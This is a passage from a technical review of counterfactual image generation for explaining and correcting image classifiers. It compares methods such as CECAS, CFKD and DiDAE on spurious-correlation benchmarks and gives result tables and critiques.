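Melistas and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders, hierarchical autoencoders and GANs on Morpho-MNIST, CelebA and brain scans. On Morpho-MNIST, the generators broadly followed their graphs, in that changing the thickness changed the intensity but not the reverse. The hierarchical autoencoder did best overall, but its images did not match the requests perfectly. The measured thickness was off by 0.09 on average after a request for a new thickness, and by 0.22 after a request for a new intensity, which should not have changed the thickness.

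Faces were harder. The benchmark reused Kladny and colleagues' graph of age, gender, beards and baldness, and trained classifiers to check the pictures. These are the hierarchical autoencoder's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and suit rare attributes better than plain accuracy:

| Attribute checked | After a request to change that attribute |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.95 |
| Age | 0.65 |
| Baldness | 0.61 |
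| Beard | 0.44 |

Baldness scored only 0.02 after a request to change age. Melistas and colleagues blame the small number of bald people in the training data. If a user asked this generator for a beard and a classifier's output did not change, the user could not conclude that the classifier ignores beards, because the generator may not have added one.

The hierarchical autoencoder needed additional training, guided by attribute classifiers, to make the requested changes. The researchers suspect that this guidance becomes too imprecise as image size increases, which would explain why the method failed at 256 × 256 pixels. At the time, nobody had connected diffusion models to a graph with several related attributes. Diffusion-based causal generators have appeared since, and *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) evaluates one with the same three tests.

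### Comparing with a true counterfactual

Effectiveness scores depend on the accuracy of an oracle. On the coloured digits, Monteiro and colleagues found that training the oracles on correlated data reduced their accuracy on digits from 99.2% to 90.7%, and resampling raised it to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, which suggested that even imperfect oracles could compare them.

*Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* (Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for doubt. The researchers generated brain scans of 2,002 simulated people, with and without a small deformation in one region. The two scans of each person were otherwise identical, so one was the true counterfactual of the other. The researchers could therefore compare a generator's counterfactual scan with the correct one pixel by pixel.

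Let $z$ be the true change in the image and $\tilde z$ the change that the generator made. The scores are

$$E=\frac{\tilde z\cdot z}{\lVert z\rVert^2},\qquad A=\sqrt{\lVert\tilde z\rVert^2-(E\lVert z\rVert)^2}$$

Effectiveness $E$ is the proportion of the intended change that the generator made, and amplification $A$ is the size of everything else it changed. Suppose the intended change to a two-pixel image is $(2,0)$ and the generator's change is $(1.8,1)$. Then $E=1.8/2=0.9$, and $A=1$ because the second pixel should not have changed.

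Stanley and colleagues tested a hierarchical autoencoder and MACAW, a causal normalizing flow. The autoencoder's effectiveness was mostly near 1, and it made fewer unwanted changes. MACAW's effectiveness varied more, and it often altered the whole brain. But an oracle trained to detect the deformation found it in 98.0% of MACAW's images and only 83.9% of the autoencoder's. The oracle misclassified some images in which the change was almost exactly right. It made no such mistakes on the true counterfactuals, so its perfect accuracy on ordinary images didn't make it reliable on generated ones.

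The simulated people also differed in overall brain shape, a nuisance variable that the generators were supposed to preserve. For brains with unusual shapes, MACAW made more unwanted changes, and the autoencoder was more likely to make too little of the intended change. An average score would hide this pattern. However, the deformation was local and independent of the other variable in the graph, so the experiment did not test whether the generators could separate correlated attributes.

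### What the data cannot supply

All of these methods need labels for the attributes and a graph that connects them, and neither is easy to get for photographs. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, criticise the graphs that researchers commonly use with CelebA. One has the same four attributes as DeepBC's experiments, with age and gender as independent causes of beards and baldness. But earlier researchers had run statistical tests on CelebA, found that age and gender are dependent, and removed photographs until the dependence disappeared. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed argue that a hidden confounder may explain the dependence, in which case the graph's arrows could be right but its assumption of no hidden common causes would be false.

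They also object that age can't be a cause of baldness because some young people are bald and some old people aren't. That objection is less convincing, since a cause only has to make its effect more likely. Still, the disagreement shows how hard it is to agree on a causal graph, even for four familiar attributes.

A causal model, like latent directions found from labels, leaves out any shortcut the developer doesn't suspect. If a developer labels smiles but not watermarks, the image network may still draw a bold watermark whenever the developer requests a smile, and nothing in the causal model will show this.

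Even a complete and correct causal graph may not determine the counterfactual. Suppose that people tilt their heads left and right equally often, whether or not they wear glasses. In one causal model, putting on glasses doesn't change the tilt. In another, it mirrors the tilt, so a head that leaned left now leans right. Both models have the same graph, produce the same collection of photographs, and pass all three of Monteiro and colleagues' tests perfectly. They differ only in what would have happened to a particular person.

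Further assumptions can rule out the mirrored version. Kladny and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, the data determine the equations up to simple transformations, but they regard their own learned equations as approximations. A change in skin texture that the generator wrongly attributes to the glasses would be much harder to notice than a mirrored head, and a classifier might respond to it.

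## Should an explainer suppress spurious changes or report them?

A causal generator can change a face's smile and keep its watermark, or change both, so someone must choose which image to show the user. The explainer can hold spurious attributes fixed, so that the explanation shows only changes that matter for the true label. Alternatively, it can let the search change whatever flips the classifier's label and report a bolder watermark as a finding about the classifier.

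The two options reflect two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the classifier if it changes attributes that the classifier uses, and faithful to the world if it changes attributes that determine the true label. The same picture can be faithful to both if the classifier uses only the mouth, but not if the classifier has learned the watermark.

### The case for suppression

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* argues for the first option and introduces a method for it, CECAS. Its example is a driving system that tells "stop" from "go". Changing the content of a traffic sign explains more, the paper argues, than changing its shape, which it regards as spurious. (The example is debatable, since stop signs have an unusual shape on purpose.)

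A better argument for suppression is that some spurious changes come from the generator rather than the classifier. Removing those makes an explanation more faithful to both the classifier and the world. In the earlier two-attribute example, classifier A uses only the smile, but a latent search also makes the watermark bolder by 0.9. Holding the watermark fixed gives the correct explanation.

CECAS works in five steps:

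1. Take the classifier's internal features for each image, from just before its final layer.
2. Train a variational autoencoder to divide these features into a causal part $C$ and a spurious part $S$. The training rewards $C$ for influencing the label, and requires $C$ and $S$ together to reproduce the features.
3. Train a small extra classifier $g$ to predict the label from $S$ alone.
4. Run an adversarial attack towards the target label, with a penalty if $g$'s output changes.
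5. Find the regions that need to change, and reset the rest of the picture to the original.

The fourth step solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(f(F(x')),y')+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_S(g(s),g(s'))$$

where $F$ is a diffusion filter like the one in ACE, $s$ and $s'$ are the spurious parts of the original and the changed image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier $f$ stays as it is.

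For the fifth step, CECAS runs a second attack that penalises the total pixel change but has no causal penalty. CECAS then marks the regions that this attack changed most and widens them slightly. If the classifier relies mainly on the watermark, the marked region could cover the watermark and miss the mouth, and the reset would then undo the change that the guidance had made to the mouth.

The main comparisons are with DiME and ACE on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA:

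| | Smile: DiME | Smile: ACE | Smile: CECAS | Age: DiME | Age: ACE | Age: CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: labels flipped | 90.0% | 77.5% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 63.5% | 96.2% |
| Validity: COUT (higher is better) | −0.28 | 0.24 | 0.68 | −0.33 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Proximity and sparsity: LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.169 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| Unwanted attribute changes: Correlation Difference (lower is better) | 2.52 | 2.76 | 2.42 | 4.00 | 5.73 | 5.33 |
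| Realism: Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | 15.8 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 17.8 | 9.7 | 5.6 |

COUT runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the classifier's confidence moves toward the target label as one picture gradually turns into the other.

CECAS does well overall, but the table gives little evidence about the effect of the causal guidance. Correlation Difference is the only score in the table that concerns other attributes, and DiME beats CECAS on it for age. The higher flip rate can't come from the penalty, because strengthening the penalty lowers the flip rate in the CECAS paper's experiments. Something else must explain the advantage over ACE, perhaps the refinement stage or the attack settings.

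The paper also used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to score the pictures. CECAS scored best on seven of eight datasets. But GPT-4o was instructed to consider whether the changed regions were causally relevant, so the scoring favours faithfulness to the world by design.

### Does the guidance hide a shortcut?

If the guidance works perfectly, classifier B, which uses only the watermark, will never change its label. That result is informative only to someone who sees the failed searches.

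Classifier C, which gives the smile and the watermark a weight of 0.5 each, is a harder case. To raise its score by 1, the unguided search raised both attributes by 1, while a guided search has to raise the smile by 2. The result is a valid counterfactual, since a smile that broad does flip the label, but the guidance hides the shortcut because nothing in the picture shows that a bolder watermark would also have raised the score.

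The CECAS paper accepts that a classifier may rely on spurious factors, but holds that changing them often fails to give a useful explanation. On CelebA smiles, the flip rate and COUT both fell steadily as the penalty grew. The paper concludes that many of the flips under a weak penalty came from shortcuts. If that is right, the less guided explanations showed what the classifier was doing, and a stronger penalty may have hidden much of it.

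The experiments can't confirm this reading, because any additional constraint tends to make flips rarer, even for a classifier without a shortcut. They also use ready-made classifiers, and nobody knows how much these rely on spurious attributes. A better test would compare a classifier with a planted shortcut to a control classifier without one. A much larger drop in the flip rate for the classifier with the shortcut would show that the penalty was blocking the shortcut.

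$S$ may also not contain the right attributes. If the watermark predicts the label as well as the mouth does, the autoencoder may put the watermark in $C$. CECAS also assumes that $C$ and $S$ are independent, which is false if the watermark tends to accompany smiles. In the two-attribute example, an $S$ independent of the smile would contain only $s-0.9c$, the part of the watermark that the smile doesn't predict. Then $g$ could learn nothing about the label from $S$, and the penalty would have no effect. The penalty does have an effect in practice, which suggests that $C$ and $S$ are imperfectly separated.

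### Using false counterfactuals as training data

Reporting spurious changes has a practical advantage because the correct label of a false counterfactual is known. If a search changes the classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, the person in the new picture still isn't smiling. The picture is then a correctly labelled example of a combination that the training data lack, a bold watermark without a smile.

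Bender and colleagues use this in counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which they first applied to the ovarian follicles:

1. Generate counterfactuals for the images in the dataset. The main experiments use SCE.
2. Show each original and its counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the causal attribute has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
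4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

True counterfactuals usually show combinations that are already common, such as a smile with a bold watermark, and adding them could strengthen the spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender therefore discard them. (In the 2025 paper, the text adds them with the target label, but the pseudocode leaves them out.)

Deciding when to stop is hard because the validation images usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training images. Bender and colleagues measure the classifier by *feedback accuracy*, the proportion of counterfactuals for validation images that the teacher accepts as true. This works only if the explainer reports spurious changes. If the explainer suppressed them, a badly biased classifier could score close to 100%.

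The CFKD experiments used five datasets. In four of them, the spurious attribute matched the label in about 98% of 1,000 images. The fifth, a set of follicle images, has a weaker, natural correlation between size and type. The scores are average group accuracies, where each group is one of the four combinations of label and spurious attribute. A classifier that uses only the watermark gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%.

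| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group-DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile (watermark) | 51.3 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour (hospital) | 55.3 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle type (size) | 65.9 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

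DFR retrains only the classifier's last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. P-ClArC finds the direction in the classifier's internal features that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. All three methods need group labels, which record whether each image has the spurious attribute. CFKD doesn't need these labels, and it also works when the correlation is complete, leaving two of the groups empty.

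After the correction, counterfactuals for the follicle classifier altered the follicle's cells instead of its size, and those for the smile classifier altered the mouth instead of the tag.

Both CFKD and its competitors had privileged information. The competitors received perfect group labels, which Bender and colleagues describe as putting CFKD at a disadvantage, but CFKD's teacher was an oracle trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who has such data could train a good classifier on it directly. In practice a person would replace the oracle. A human teacher did improve the classifier in a test on the squares, though judging a square's brightness is much easier than judging tissue. A teacher that checked whether the changes fell inside the region of the causal attribute also improved the classifier. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than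 chance, so the correct labels matter and not just the additional images.

Accuracy also depends on the explainer. On the tumour images, it fell from 55.3% to 48.4% when DiME's counterfactuals replaced SCE's, and stayed at 55.3% with ACE's. On the tagged smiles, ACE did almost as well as SCE (79.4% against 79.6%).

### Shortcuts that arise by chance

A spurious correlation can arise by accident, without a cause such as a photo agency. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) points out that this can happen when one class has few examples. If half of all images have some irrelevant attribute, the probability that it has the same value in all $n$ images of the rare class is $2^{1-n}$. For ten images this is 1 in 512, so among a thousand independent attributes of this kind, we should expect about two to have the same value in all ten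 images.

More images of the common class help because they show that the attribute is just as frequent there, but too many make training harder. In a test with 100 tumour images and a planted hospital correlation, accuracy rose as the researchers added healthy images, then fell at 30 healthy images per tumour image.

Hackstein and Bender then applied CFKD to imbalanced data, using 1,000 counterfactuals labelled by an oracle. They compared it with training on balanced batches and with focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that the classifier finds difficult. These are the F1 scores for 100 images of the rare class:

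| Task and imbalance | Balanced batches | Focal loss | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, 10 to 1 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 89.6 |
| Smile, 30 to 1 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| Gender, 10 to 1 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Gender, 30 to 1 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Tumour, 10 to 1 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Tumour, 30 to 1 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 |

The gains were smaller with 200 images of the rare class, and for tumours at 30 to 1 there was no gain over balanced batches. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing shortcuts. This version adds every counterfactual, true or false, so the classifier receives many new examples of the rare class, labelled by an oracle that was trained on better data. That should help even if the classifier had no shortcut.

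### The 2026 comparison

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared the same correction methods again and added a second version of four datasets, in which the correlation affects only one class. Half of the non-smiling faces have a bold watermark, for example, but only 2% of the smiling ones do. Each training set had 800 images, with just eight in the rarest group. The average group accuracies for the new versions were:

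| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group-DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smile (watermark) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour (hospital) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine dataset versions and second in two. On the remaining one, the new tumour dataset, it brought no improvement on average, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The counterfactuals looked plausible, but nobody knows what a correct counterfactual of a tissue sample should look like. Some changed the cells and others changed the colour of the stain. A broad search for better settings would have taken too much computing time.

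The other methods' weakness is that somebody has to supply the group labels. The researchers tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. It was almost perfect on the squares but gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. On the original smile dataset, only 20% of the faces it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on that dataset dropped from 68.7% to 57.0%. SpRAy did find two patterns that nobody had planted: a black bar across some tissue images, and background colour in the hair photographs.

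Although it is presented as a reproducibility study, the study isn't an independent check of CFKD. Both researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper, and CFKD's scores on the five shared datasets are identical to the earlier ones. The new material is the evidence about the other methods and the additional datasets. Some of it makes CFKD's lead look smaller. On the follicles, the uncorrected classifier now scores 72.5% instead of 65.9%, and DFR scores 82.7% instead of 73.3%. CFKD scores 83.9%, but the follicle test set has only about 150 images, so its 1.2-point lead over DFR means little.

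The design also put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on images the classifier hasn't seen, but here it reused training images, and only 32 for every dataset except the follicles. The classifier usually labelled all 32 correctly already, so there was almost nothing to learn from them.

### Editing one component at a time

CFKD is slow with SCE, which produces about 0.02 counterfactuals per second. At that rate, four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images take more than two days. Bender and Morik (2026) introduced DiDAE in *VISUAL DISENTANGLED DIFFUSION AUTOENCODERS* to remove this bottleneck. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* extends DiDAE.

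DiDAE's large pretrained vision model, known as a foundation model, turns an image into a list of numbers $z$. DiDAE describes $z$ as a sum of directions $v_k$ with coefficients $c_k$. An edit changes one coefficient:

$$z' = z + (c_k'-c_k)\,v_k$$

A diffusion model then generates an image from $z'$ and a second code. The second code is computed from the original image and preserves details that $z$ doesn't determine, such as pose and layout.

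The directions can come from labelled attributes, the main directions of variation in the data, or a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each $z$ using only a few of its thousands of directions. The new coefficient $c_k'$ is the largest or smallest value found in a set of validation images, so the edit goes no further than real images do.

To explain a classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear approximation of it, $P(z)=w^Tz+b$, and uses the sign of $w^Tv_k$ to decide whether to raise or lower the coefficient of $v_k$. For example, if $w^Tv_k=0.5$ and the coefficient rises from −1 to its maximum of 3, the score rises by 2. That is enough to move an image with a score of −1.5 across the boundary at zero, but not one with a score of −2.5. The method is fast because no step requires a gradient.

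The October 2026 paper measures correction by *gain*, the share of the error that retraining removes. For example, raising average group accuracy from 72.7% to 79.1% removes 6.4 of the 27.3 points of error, a gain of 23.4%.

| Explainer | Squares: images per second | Squares: gain | Blond hair: images per second | Blond hair: gain | Tumour: images per second | Tumour: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
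| FastDiME | 2.4 | 66.3% | 1.5 | 13.1% | 0.43 | 15.3% |
| SCE | 0.02 | 90.6% | 0.02 | 23.4% | 0.02 | 22.2% |
| DAE | 57.1 | 0.0% | 15.6 | 5.0% | 1.07 | 12.5% |
| DiDAE | 47.8 | 77.0% | 14.3 | 35.5% | 0.35 | 35.0% |

DAE is about as fast as DiDAE or faster, but its mixed edits are much less useful for retraining. DiDAE's lead over SCE is fairly clear on hair colour, but on the tumour images its gain varied by about 10 points between runs, and SCE had only one run. In Bender and Morik's earlier version, SCE was slightly ahead on hair colour, at 23.4% against 20.4%. That version used a lossier way of computing the second code. It also moved $z$ along a direction until the linear imitation's score had the same size but the opposite sign, without checking whether real images lie that far along it.

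Because each direction has a fixed meaning, a teacher can judge each direction once instead of every picture. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 pictures per direction, the teacher makes 10 decisions instead of 3,000. On the squares, this worked as well as an oracle that judged each picture (80.1% against 79.2%). On hair colour, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% because the directions are less cleanly separated.

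A simpler repair is to delete the spurious direction from $z$ and retrain a linear classifier on what remains. For hair colour, this gave a gain of 22.6%, compared with 70.6% for retraining the same kind of classifier on counterfactuals. According to the paper, the gain was smaller because a foundation model stores the same attribute in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others. A failed flip therefore does not prove that a classifier ignores an attribute, since an edit along one direction may not change everything the classifier uses.

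Retraining also helped with shortcuts that DiDAE's ranking had found. For the fireboat classifier, average group accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, mostly because of improvement on images without a water jet, as expected if the jet was the problem. The result for railway tracks is much weaker. Accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a 21.6% reduction in error, but the classifier had misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the one freight car alone would raise the average by 0.9 points.

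### Choosing by purpose

An auditor who wants to know what a classifier has learned needs to see the spurious changes, preferably one at a time, as DiDAE tries to show them. A guided search is still useful as a second run. If holding the watermark fixed makes flips much rarer for this classifier than for a control classifier without the shortcut, that is evidence that the classifier relies on the watermark. The auditor therefore needs to see the failed attempts to flip the prediction as well as the successful ones.

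Suppressing spurious changes makes most sense when the explanation is advice to a person. Learning that the pneumonia classifier would have predicted "healthy" without the hospital's marker on the X-ray doesn't help a patient recover. But the CECAS paper treats causal changes as the actionable ones, and a change can be one without being the other. A photographer can easily change a watermark, which is spurious, while nobody can become younger, although age does determine the label "young". Good advice also has to be true of the classifier, so someone should first check that the classifier uses the causal attribute at all. And a person who wants to contest a decision, for example because the classifier treated men and women differently, needs to see the change that a guided explainer would leave out.

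Suppressing spurious changes is counterproductive when the goal is to produce training data. If CECAS worked perfectly, it would return only true counterfactuals, which CFKD discards, so CFKD would gain no training data. The pictures don't have to be good explanations, though. A false counterfactual that changes the watermark and, unnecessarily, the background can still teach the classifier to ignore the watermark, as long as the picture is realistic and the teacher's label is right.
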